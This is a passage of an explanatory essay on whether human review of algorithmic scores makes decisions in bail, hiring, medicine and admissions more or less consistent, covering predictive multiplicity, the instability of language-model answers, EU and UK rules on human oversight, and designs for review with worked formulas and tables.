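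The Dane County judge may therefore have been correcting a badly chosen cutoff rather than spotting exceptional defendants. If so, the court could get much of the benefit by raising the cutoff for everyone, without variation between judges. The trial offers little evidence that the judge was good at finding exceptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues examined overrides of each type of recommendation separately and concluded that the judge's overrides were not necessarily correct.

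### Hiring managers and doctors

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An earlier version, which covers 131 of the firms' locations, found that employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15 percent longer than those hired before. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average.

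Hiring with the test and human review therefore seems to have worked better than hiring without the test, but managers would probably have done better still by overriding the test less often. The evidence on overrides is weaker than the evidence on the test, because managers who override often may also differ in other ways that make staff leave.

In these firms, unlike in the bail court, frequent overrides were a warning sign. One possible reason is that a manager with a fixed number of vacancies can't override the test just by being lenient. Hiring one applicant means rejecting another, so an override usually means the manager ranks the applicants differently from the test. A bail judge who releases more people than the tool recommends may still rank defendants by risk exactly as the tool does.

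Evidence on medical guidelines is mixed. Angelova and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Abaluck and co-authors examined the treatment of atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors did no better than chance. However, a doctor might have been responding to something the researchers could not measure, as in the broken-leg example. The bail study is less open to this objection because it measures the results of overrides, whatever the reasons for them.

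Finkelstein and co-authors found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. Angelova and colleagues suggest that this may reflect greater expertise. Doctors who depart from the guidelines when their own health is at stake presumably believe they have good reasons, although they could also be overconfident.

### When decisions have more than one aim

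A judge may do worse than an algorithm at preventing misconduct because the judge also has other goals. For example, a judge might accept a higher risk of a missed court date to keep a single parent at home. In the bail study, this would count as poor prediction, even if the judge had assessed the risk perfectly.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law doesn't allow bail judges to pursue such aims. They also tested other explanations for the judges' worse performance. To allow for judges who care more about violence than about missed court dates, they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. To check whether judges favoured particular defendants, they grouped cases by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, and at least 74 percent of judges did worse in every group. About a third of judges produced smaller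 racial disparities than the tool among equally risky defendants, which could mean that they gave up some accuracy for fairness, but the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too.

These tests answer the objection well for violence and race, but less well for factors such as family circumstances, which vary within every group. Angelova and colleagues accept that a judge with unlawful aims would fail at the legal task but would not necessarily be bad at predicting misconduct.

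Judges' aims other than reducing risk also don't explain the worst results well. A judge who detained people for reasons unrelated to risk should do about as well as random selection. To do worse, the judge would have to release riskier people more readily, perhaps by showing mercy to young defendants, as judges in Virginia did. But the results were similar across age groups. And it is hard to think of a legitimate aim that would lead a judge to detain more people after an unrelated defendant's arrest.

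The objection is much stronger at sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims but a risk score usually predicts only one outcome. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to measure whether discretion improves sentences. Suppose two burglars each have a 30 percent chance of rearrest, but one stole from an elderly neighbour who had trusted him with a key. A judge who gives that burglar a longer sentence may be punishing the breach of trust rather than predicting another crime, and rearrest records can't show whether the judge was right.

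But a good reason to depart from a score does not justify differences between judges. Lawmakers could add the breach of trust to the sentencing guidelines if judges agree that it makes the crime worse, but if judges disagree, the burglar's sentence will depend on which judge he gets. The federal judges surveyed in 1979 rarely agreed on the purpose of a sentence. Many overrides at sentencing would therefore probably reflect the judge's view of punishment rather than anything unusual about the offender.

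## Is the automated part consistent in the first place?

Automated decisions can also vary, although the comparison with full automation has so far assumed that they don't. A fixed formula gives the same result for the same inputs, but a person's score also depends on who recorded the inputs, which version of the formula was running, and which of several equally accurate formulas the developers happened to choose. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to an identical question.

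### Same person, different inputs or cutoffs

In Kentucky's old bail score, a pending case was worth 7 of the 24 points, and a defendant needed fewer than 14 to be recommended for lenient bail. A defendant with a pending case whose other answers came to 10 points would have been recommended for lenient bail only if the officer missed the pending case. Software can cause such errors too, as when faulty database queries in Allegheny County gave most families the wrong score.

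Agencies can also apply different rules to the same data. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested two automatic alert rules on the same 500 home readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight. One rule used fixed thresholds and marked 55.8 percent of the readings as needing attention within a day. The other compared each reading with the patient's previous 30 days of readings and marked 9.4 percent. Each rule always gives the same result for the same data, but two clinics that chose different rules would disagree about at least 46 percent of these readings.

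### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even with the same data and the same cutoff, two models can be equally accurate overall and still make different predictions about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) gives a formal definition. Let R(f) be the error rate of a model f, and let ε be a small tolerance, which may be zero. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if there is a model f for which

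R(f) − R(f_best) ≤ ε, and f(xᵢ) ≠ f_best(xᵢ) for at least one person i

For example, suppose two models predict whether ten defendants will miss a court date.

| Defendants | Would miss court? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | High risk | High risk |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 | No | Low risk | Low risk |
| 7 | Yes | High risk | Low risk |
| 8 | No | Low risk | High risk |
| 9 | Yes | Low risk | High risk |
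| 10 | No | High risk | Low risk |

Each model is right about eight of the ten defendants. Each labels four as high risk, makes one false alarm and misses one person who won't appear. A court that looked only at these totals would have no reason to prefer either model, but four defendants' labels depend on which one it uses. For example, only Model A gives a low-risk label to Defendant 8, who would come to court.

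When two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of people they disagree about therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 40 percent here. Two models with error rates of 30 percent each could disagree about up to 60 percent of people.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), by Marx, Calmon and Ustun, measured how much competing models disagree, using records of criminal defendants. For one model that a developer might reasonably have used, they found a competing model that made the opposite prediction for 17 percent of people. For predictions of violent crime, 72.9 percent of Black defendants and 37.2 percent of white defendants would each get a different prediction from at least one model whose error rate was within 1 percentage point of the best. These are worst cases, because the method searches for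 the models that disagree most. Two developers working normally would probably produce models that agree more often.

People near the cutoff are the most exposed to arbitrary predictions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studied medical models, found that some patients' predictions depended on the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. A noise audit that gave the finished model the same patient twice would find no inconsistency, because the seed had its effect during training. To detect it, an auditor would have to retrain the model with a different seed and compare the two versions.

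### Two scores for the same college applicant

If a human reviewer sees only one of several possible scores, the arbitrary part of that score may affect the decision, or the reviewer's judgment may offset it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment that tested this at a highly selective American university, using 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions cycle.

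The researchers trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. The models differed only in their training data, which was the previous year's applications for one and the previous two years' for the other. They scored 86.9 and 87.8 on a measure of how well a model ranks applicants, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Admissions officers saw the prediction as a number from 1 to 10, and the two models gave different numbers to 73.2 percent of applicants. The average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points.

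For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show. The readers, who were experienced admissions officers, did not know which model a score came from. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and they used the score mainly to decide which applications deserved early attention. The score never automatically admitted or eliminated anyone.

Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants shown with their higher score and 4.0 percent of those shown with their lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. It also did not grow as the scores moved further apart. Among the 462 applicants whose scores differed by five points, those shown with the higher score were admitted less often. (This comparison uses the article's admission rates, because its table reverses the sign of the effect for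 some of these applicants.)

The officers therefore seem to have kept most of the arbitrary variation from affecting admissions. But the data rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point. If the usual chance of admission is 4 percent, a one-point effect would change an applicant's chances by a quarter.

It is also unclear why the officers' decisions varied less than the models' scores. The officers may have used the score but ignored small differences, or they may have given it hardly any weight. If they gave it hardly any weight, they would have kept the models' arbitrariness out of their decisions, but the score would also have done little to make them agree with one another. The experiment did not test whether two officers would decide the same application alike. Reviewers who rely heavily on software, like the pathologists who nearly copied its Ki67 percentages, would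 probably pass on most of the arbitrary variation.

### Language models that change their answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most probable word, but small differences in how the provider's computers do the calculations can still change an answer.

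In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 legal questions, 20 times each, with the temperature at zero. The questions summarised real federal appeals, and the models had to say which side should win. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the arguments were weighed.

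The researchers chose these 500 appeals because each had divided a panel of three judges two to one, so comparing the judges with the models on them makes judges look much less consistent than they are in ordinary cases. Two of the three possible pairs of judges disagreed in every appeal, a disagreement rate of 67 percent. Even if each model's unstable answers had split ten to ten, two runs of Claude 3.5 would have differed on only about 6 percent of questions and two runs of Gemini 1.5 on about 27 percent.

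Newer models appear steadier than those older ones, although the tests differ. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 6 of 90 answers about legal documents when asked the same questions again under one set of conditions, and 9 of 90 under another. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models each judged customer support conversations against a written rule three times. Agreement (kappa) between repeats ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Agreement between models from different companies averaged 0.71 with English rules and 0.55 with Korean ones, so the choice of model affected the verdicts more than rerunning the same model did.

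Some of the worst figures come from stricter definitions of consistency. National Law Review reports a study in which the best model, Sonnet 4, was consistent only 57 percent of the time on complex legal tasks. That study required both the reasoning and the outcome to match, so runs that reached the same outcome for different reasons counted as inconsistent.

Kim and colleagues compared how a program built on Claude Opus 4.6 and six clinicians (three doctors and three nurse practitioners) sorted patients' home readings into four levels of urgency. Over five runs on 100 readings, the program had a kappa of 0.85, which implies that two runs agreed about 92 percent of the time. Two clinicians agreed 60 percent of the time on a separate set of 500 readings, close to the 63 percent for clinicians who sorted written psychiatric cases in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier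 AI chatbots* (2026).

The program's advantage over a single clinician is smaller. It gave the same answer in all five runs for 83 percent of readings, while clinicians matched their own earlier answers 76 percent of the time on average. Kim and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that built the program, describe it as more consistent than most of the clinicians, but three of the six clinicians matched their own answers at least 85 percent of the time. The program was least consistent in judging which readings were urgent (kappa 0.62).

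How developers build a system around a language model affects its consistency too. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran several systems ten times on each of 50 medical scenarios. A model with web search changed its answer between runs on 13 of the scenarios. A system that followed a written clinical guideline step by step was right in all ten runs on 47 of them.

### New wording and new versions

Irrelevant details sometimes affect language models less than they affect people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had considered in an experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant, which had slightly swayed the judges, did not. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a second test, in which judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's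 law should apply to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found similar stability when researchers added emotional stories to immigration cases. The stories had no effect on six of the eight models, and only Llama-3-8B, a small older model, shifted by more than 3 percentage points. But these cases depended on clear limits, such as whether someone had applied for asylum within 365 days. An ordinary formula could apply such a limit with no variation.

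Models are less consistent when a task needs more judgement. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* added medically irrelevant details to patient descriptions. In all four models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the details raised the predicted risk of hospitalisation and made the predictions more variable. Translating a rule can also change how a model applies it. In the customer support test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the rule literally in 78 percent of its verdicts on ambiguous cases when the rule was in Korean, and in 65 percent when it was in English.

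A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 cases under an invented law in which a requirement applies unless there is an exemption, and something else can cancel the exemption. In March 2026, the model got seven cases wrong. It was asked about each of the seven ten more times, and all 70 answers were wrong. When the test was repeated in April, most of the errors had disappeared, although the model's name was the same.

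An applicant with one of those seven sets of facts would have been refused every time in March and probably accepted in April. Repeating the question on the same day would have shown perfect consistency. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a fixed rule engine as an alternative, so they have an interest in this result, but they have published their test cases and scripts.

### One arbitrary choice for everyone

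Arbitrary differences between judges affect different people in different courtrooms, but if every institution uses the same model, its arbitrary decisions affect the same people everywhere. Suppose ten employers consider a borderline applicant, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of rejecting her. The chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten instead buy the same screening model, and half of the equally accurate models they could have bought would reject her, the expected number of rejections is still five, but the chance that all ten reject her rises to 50 percent.

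When a person can apply to several employers and needs only one to say yes, arbitrary decisions are worse if every employer makes the same ones. If decisions vary, an applicant rejected by one employer still has a chance with another, even if no employer decides more carefully.

The argument is weaker when one institution makes the decision once. A defendant can't take a bail hearing to ten courts, so variation between judges only makes the outcome depend on which judge hears the case instead of which model the court uses. A shared model at least gives two defendants with identical files the same result, and a court that discovers a mistake in it can correct it for everyone. But the same model may assess a defendant again after a later arrest, and the choice of model can do more harm to a group if equally good models often disagree about its members.

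Both kinds of luck are hard to justify to the person affected. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) asks what could justify denying someone parole based on one model's prediction when an equally good model would have led to release. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this problem. A prisoner could ask the same question about two equally competent judges. The law professor Eric Posner, whose experiments the Chicago article describes, would still have a person decide the closest cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

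Buying models from different companies may not bring back much useful variety. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a term from real contracts and asked people and language models to predict the missing term. The models were right 88 percent of the time and experienced lawyers 59 percent, and models from different developers kept giving the same answer. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, the models were right only about 60 percent of the time, which was still better than the lawyers. A party to an unusual deal might therefore get the same wrong answer from every model.

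### When human review reduces variation

Human review can make outcomes more consistent than full automation if the score itself varies enough. Suppose the score for one case has a standard deviation of τ across the models, versions or runs that an agency might have used. Reviewers' unaided judgements have a standard deviation of σ, and every reviewer gives the score a weight of w. If the arbitrary part of the score is unrelated to the reviewers' own views, then

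variance with review = w²τ² + (1 − w)²σ²

The variance is τ² under full automation and σ² with no algorithm. The table shows the standard deviations when σ is 10 and w is 0.5. The values in the middle column would be higher if reviewers differed in how much weight they gave the score.

| Variation in the score (τ) | Full automation | Human review | No algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 10 |
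| 2 | 2 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 11.2 | 10 |

With this weight, review is more consistent than full automation when τ is above about 0.58σ, and more consistent than unaided reviewers when τ is below about 1.73σ. Between those values it is more consistent than either, because the reviewers' errors and the score's errors partly cancel.

An agency that uses one fixed formula has a τ of zero from day to day, so review can only add variation compared with full automation. Review would probably also add variation to the program that Kim and colleagues tested, since its runs agreed with one another far more often than clinicians did. Review is more likely to help when an agency switches models, or when several agencies use different models and want similar people to get similar results.

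The clearest case is a data error that every reviewer can spot and correct, like the family histories missing from Allegheny's scores. Reviewers who see only the score can't do this.

Agencies have cheaper ways to reduce random variation in the score. Averaging four independent runs of a language model halves τ, and averaging several equally accurate models makes the result depend less on any one of them. But averaging doesn't remove errors that recur on every run. In the legal document test, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 25 of the 30 items the same answer all twelve times, and four of those answers were wrong. A reviewer who corrected two of those four would make the decisions less consistent but more accurate.

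## Which forms of review keep decisions consistent, and does the law allow them?

An agency could make its decisions exactly as consistent as its algorithm by telling reviewers to confirm every output. But in many places, the law may treat those decisions as automated even if a person signed them. If reviewers sometimes depart from the algorithm, the agency can argue more strongly that a person was involved, but inconsistency can return. The most promising designs leave reviewers free to override the algorithm and are meant to get different reviewers to do so in the same cases.

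### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

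Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply when a person signs off on a decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sends banks a score for how likely a customer is to repay. The bank makes the lending decision, but the Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. European data protection authorities also advise that a token check does not count as human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

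The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could then become the default in areas such as employment and credit, and that human intervention might become a formality. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but it must still negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted its own position (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*). The existing Article 22 applies until they agree.

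Britain rewrote its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which counts a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Act lets organisations automate most significant decisions as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. California's privacy regulations, which businesses using such systems must follow from January 2027, are more specific about the reviewer. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

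The EU's AI Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any given case. The article sets no target for how often they should do so and does not require two reviewers to reach the same decision.

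These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice among the Annex III uses, and medical devices among the regulated products. Most systems already in use by the relevant date will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

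Adding a reviewer may not exempt an employer from these duties either. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance takes into account how much a system actually influences decisions about staff. A system may still count as high-risk when a manager formally makes the final choice.

### Confirming everything and reviewing nothing

The law and the goal of consistency conflict less than they seem to. Reviewers must legally be able to depart from the output for good reason, but a departure causes inconsistency only if other reviewers would not have made it. Suppose an algorithm scores 1,000 files and gets 50 badly wrong, and compare three offices.

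| Office | What each reviewer does | Wrong scores corrected | Sound scores overridden | Chance that two reviewers disagree about a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | Overrides every wrong score | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| C | Catches half the wrong scores and overrides 5% of the sound ones, at random | 25 | about 48 | 11.5% |

Offices A and B are equally consistent, but only B reviews decisions. Office C's reviewers spoil nearly twice as many decisions as they fix, even though its override rate, the highest at about 7 percent, could suggest that it takes review most seriously.

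A regulator therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether review is real. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would probably pass all three offices, since each has trained staff and a way to override the score. To tell them apart, someone would have to give the reviewers files with known errors.

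### The apartment-price experiment

*(De)Noise* reports one of the few experiments to compare how forms of review affect consistency. Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues analysed apartment price estimates from 643 members of the American public, recruited online. After practising on ten apartments with known prices, participants all estimated the prices of the same 30 apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side from facts such as floor area, number of rooms and monthly fees. Each then reviewed their own estimates in one of five randomly assigned ways.

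One group saw every apartment again. Another also saw a statistical model's price for each, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The other three groups reviewed their estimates in 15 side-by-side pairs. The computer picked these pairs at random for one group, and for the other two it picked pairs that the participant had put in the opposite order from most people. It showed only one of those two groups which apartment most people would consider more expensive.

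The researchers measured inconsistency as the distance between a person's estimate and the average estimate for that apartment:

inconsistency = |person's estimate − average estimate|

The gain in consistency is the average distance of people's estimates from their mean before review, minus the same distance after it. For example, if three people price an apartment at $800,000, $1 million and $1.2 million, their prices are on average about $133,000 from the mean. If they revise their prices to $900,000, $1 million and $1.1 million, the distance halves and the gain is about $67,000. The measure does not depend on the apartment's true price, so people could become more consistent while moving further from it.

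| Form of review | Estimates changed | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 29% | $7,600 (not significant) | $2,300 (not significant) |
| One by one, with machine advice | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| Random pairs | 29% | $400 (not significant) | −$7,800 (no significant gain) |
| Selected pairs | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| Selected pairs, with the majority's view | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

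A second look by itself did almost nothing to make estimates more consistent. People who reviewed their estimates one by one changed more than a quarter of them, which moved the average estimate by $65,000, but they ended up no closer to one another. How much reviewers change is therefore a poor sign of whether review is working.

Machine advice had by far the largest effect. The average gap between two people's estimates shrank by about 16 percent of the average estimate, compared with about 4 percent for selected pairs. (These figures are double the change in the Gini coefficient.) Estimates converged this much even though participants left their own unchanged 33 percent of the time. They copied the model's price exactly about 31 percent of the time, a split much like that among the British doctors who saw a cancer risk calculator. If the researchers had used the model's price without asking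 anyone, there would have been no variation.

Selected pairs did much better on a different measure, which was how often a person's estimates put two apartments in a different order from the majority's. Machine advice reduced this by 7.5 percentage points, and the two kinds of selected pairs reduced it by 6.9 and 7.1 points, although participants in those groups could revise only some of their estimates. Selected pairs probably did better here because comparing pairs corrects pattern noise but leaves much of the level noise. Someone who prices every apartment $300,000 too low can still put them all in the right order, so no pair would reveal the error.

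Telling people the majority's view made no significant difference, so an agency could use selected pairs without telling staff what to decide. The agency would not need to know the correct answers either, because the researchers trained the program that picked the pairs only on other people's comparisons of apartments. That makes the method attractive for sentencing or benefits, where a correct answer may not exist. However, reviewing selected pairs took participants longer than making their first estimates, at least when they did not see the majority's view. The researchers also acknowledge that steering everyone towards the majority could suppress a minority's reasonable disagreement.

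The participants were not professionals, and their answers did not affect anyone's home or liberty. The model was also good at this task. In a pilot with criminal records, where the advice was right only 58 percent of the time, it had no significant effect on consistency. It increased agreement on some cases and reduced it on others, typically where people were right at first and the advice led some of them to the wrong answer.

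### How strong the evidence is for each design

Researchers have tested other forms of review less directly. Many of the tests measured accuracy or how often people followed the algorithm, and some of the best evidence on consistency comes from settings without an algorithm.

| Design | Main evidence | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of a change | Federal sentencing ranges | Consistency, but not with a risk score |
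| Written reasons for overrides | Sentencing appeals | Consistency, but other rules changed too |
| Second approval of overrides | Allegheny County's child-protection hotline | How often workers followed a flag |
| Own judgement before seeing the score | Online experiments | Accuracy |
| Advice or review in selected cases only | Online experiments on selective advice | Accuracy |
| Two readers with arbitration | English breast screening | Disagreement before arbitration |
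| Averaging several reviewers | Mathematics | Consistency, if reviewers are independent |
| Joint reviews with discussion | Restaurant inspections | Consistency, without an algorithm |

### Making overrides smaller or harder

An agency can limit how far reviewers may adjust a score. If the limit is 5 points either way, two reviewers can never end up more than 10 points apart. But the limit produces more agreement when the score is further off. Suppose the reviewers' own views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and each reviewer moves the score as close to their own view as the limit allows. If the score matches their average view, the standard deviation of the final figures is about 4.3. If the score is 20 points too high, the standard deviation falls to about 1.3, because nearly everyone lowers the score by the full 5 points, which leaves it 15 points too high.

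The binding federal sentencing guidelines worked somewhat like this, and judges' average sentences moved closer together under them. But those judges could sentence outside the range in unusual cases. Reviewers of a high-risk AI system would probably need similar freedom, because Article 14 requires that they be able to disregard or reverse a score, and someone who can move it by only 5 points can't do that. An agency could let reviewers make small adjustments on their own and send larger ones to a colleague.

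Requiring written reasons makes overrides harder for the reviewer without forbidding them. How much this helps seems to depend on whether anyone reads the reasons. Kentucky's judges, who needed to write only a couple of words to justify an override, continued to differ widely. Federal judges' rates of sentencing below the guidelines were most similar when appeal courts were strictest, although other rules changed in the same period.

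If reviewers must give reasons only for overrides, busy reviewers have an incentive to confirm. An agency could reduce this problem by also requiring reasons for a random sample of confirmations. If several reviewers give the same reason for overriding, such as a recent change in a family's circumstances, the agency could add that fact to the algorithm or write a rule about it. If each reviewer gives a different reason for similar files, the overrides are more likely to be noise.

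Requiring a second person to approve each override has less predictable effects. Suppose supervisors approve half of all requests, regardless of the case. If 10 percent of reviewers would override a recommendation, requiring approval cuts the chance that two reviewers' decisions on the same case end in different outcomes from 18 to 9.5 percent. But if the recommendation is so poor that 90 percent would override it, requiring approval raises that chance from 18 to almost 50 percent. A supervisor who can recognise bad recommendations would avoid much of this problem, but one who is simply reluctant to approve overrides would not.

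In Allegheny County, requiring a supervisor's approval may have had little effect of its own. Such a requirement could also create a legal difficulty under California's test, because a worker who can only request a change may not have the authority to make one. If so, the supervisor would have to examine the file too.

Letting only the most accurate reviewers override the algorithm would avoid some of these problems, but the study of bail judges could not reliably identify those few judges.

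### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who has to write down a view before seeing the algorithm's score can't just copy the score. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 people recruited online. Each participant read descriptions of 50 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or commit another crime if released before trial. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened.

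The mean squared error was 0.281 for people with no advice and 0.230 for people who made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. The algorithm's own error was about 0.20. Unaided participants did worse than if they had always answered 50 percent, which would have given an error of 0.25. An earlier experiment that Noti and Chen describe also found that people predicted best when they made their own estimate first. Noti and Chen do not report whether participants also agreed more with one another.

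Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the algorithm's score will probably differ more from one another than those who see it first, because the score anchors them less, but the added inconsistency may be acceptable. All the participants in the apartment experiment made their own judgments first, and machine advice still brought those judgments much closer together.

This design also fits the law well. A record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the score is good evidence that a person considered the case, especially if it shows that they sometimes kept their view afterwards. If an agency has two people do this independently for a sample of files, it can measure how much they disagree before and after seeing the score. That would show whether its review process is more consistent than unaided judgement.

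### Advice and review for selected cases

Noti and Chen also built a program that looked at a participant's first estimate and showed the algorithm's estimate only if it was likely to be more accurate. Participants saw the algorithm's estimate in 37 percent of cases, and their mean squared error fell to 0.219. When the program chose cases at random, the error was 0.245. People also paid more attention to advice when they did not always get it. Selective advice scored 0.81 on the researchers' measure of influence, compared with 0.32 for constant advice.

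The improvement came with an increase in one kind of error. Compared with people who always saw the advice, those who saw it selectively mistook fewer harmless defendants for risky ones (23 percent versus 38 percent) but missed more of the defendants who did break their release terms (51 percent versus 42 percent). A court mainly concerned about missing defendants in the second group might prefer to show the advice every time.

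Selective advice could make reviewers more consistent if it reaches the outliers. Suppose four reviewers put a defendant's risk at 30, 45, 55 and 70, and the algorithm's score is 50. The standard deviation of their estimates is 14.6. If all four see the score and give it a weight of 0.3, the standard deviation falls to 10.2. If only the reviewers at 30 and 70 see the score and give it a weight of 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 4.5. But a program that advises the wrong reviewers could leave an outlier alone and move a sensible reviewer towards a bad score. Average accuracy doesn't show which effect is larger.

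McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, used a simulated hiring task in which each participant made 25 decisions. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. They outperformed both unaided people and every algorithm alone. Such results are unusual. In a review they cite, people with an algorithm's help beat both unaided people and the algorithm in only 16 of 53 articles. The experiment measured the quality of decisions, so it can't show whether participants hired the same applicants.

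An agency can instead have people review only the cases where the algorithm's output is uncertain. Automating the clear cases is a reliable way to limit inconsistency, because reviewers have no chance to disagree about them.

This design is also one of the hardest to reconcile with EU law. The automated decisions involve no person, so Article 22 applies to each one with a significant effect. A public agency would usually need a specific law that authorises automation and protects the people affected. British law now allows this design more readily. An agency might also lower the legal risk by automating only approvals, which few people will contest, and having a person consider every refusal. But reviewers would then see even the clear refusals and have more opportunities to disagree.

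### More than one reviewer

English breast screening uses two readers and settles their disagreements by arbitration. If the arbitrator is in effect a third reader who judges independently, the final decision is whatever at least two of the three would choose. If a share p of readers would override a recommendation, the share of such panels that would override it is

3p² − 2p³

When p is 18 percent, this is about 8.6 percent. Two panels would then disagree in about 16 percent of cases, and two single readers in about 30 percent. When readers are evenly split, two panels still disagree half the time, so arbitration doesn't improve consistency in the most divisive cases. The screening records show how often the first two readers disagreed, but not how often a different pair and arbitrator would have reached a different result.

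The AI Act requires review by two people only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work.

The rule protects people from false matches by making rejection more likely, but whether it also makes decisions more consistent depends on the strength of the match. Suppose 80 percent of trained staff would confirm a particular match. Two people working alone would disagree 32 percent of the time. A pair confirms only if both members do, which happens 64 percent of the time if they judge independently, so two pairs would disagree 46 percent of the time. For a weak match that only 20 percent would confirm, the rule cuts disagreement from 32 to about 8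 percent.

For numerical judgements, an agency can take an average. If n reviewers judge a case independently and each has a variance of σ², the variance of their average is

(σ² + σ² + … + σ²) / n² = nσ² / n² = σ²/n

Averaging four reviewers therefore halves the standard deviation, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. The apartment experiment gives an idea of the benefit to accuracy. The program that had learned from the majority's comparisons ordered about 88 percent of pairs correctly by price, whereas individual participants' first estimates did so for about 76 percent. The comparison is only rough because the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

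A shared score weakens the benefit. Suppose each reviewer gives the score a weight of w, and the score itself varies by τ between the models or runs that the agency might have used. The variance of the average is then

w²τ² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

Adding reviewers reduces only the second term. If the agency always uses the same fixed formula, τ is zero. Averaging still divides the remaining noise by n, but does not correct an error in the score. The table assumes that σ is 10, w is 0.5 and the reviewers' unaided views are right on average.

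| Reviewers | Standard deviation, no score | Standard deviation, shared score with τ = 6 | Mean squared error, no score | Mean squared error, fixed score 20 points too high |
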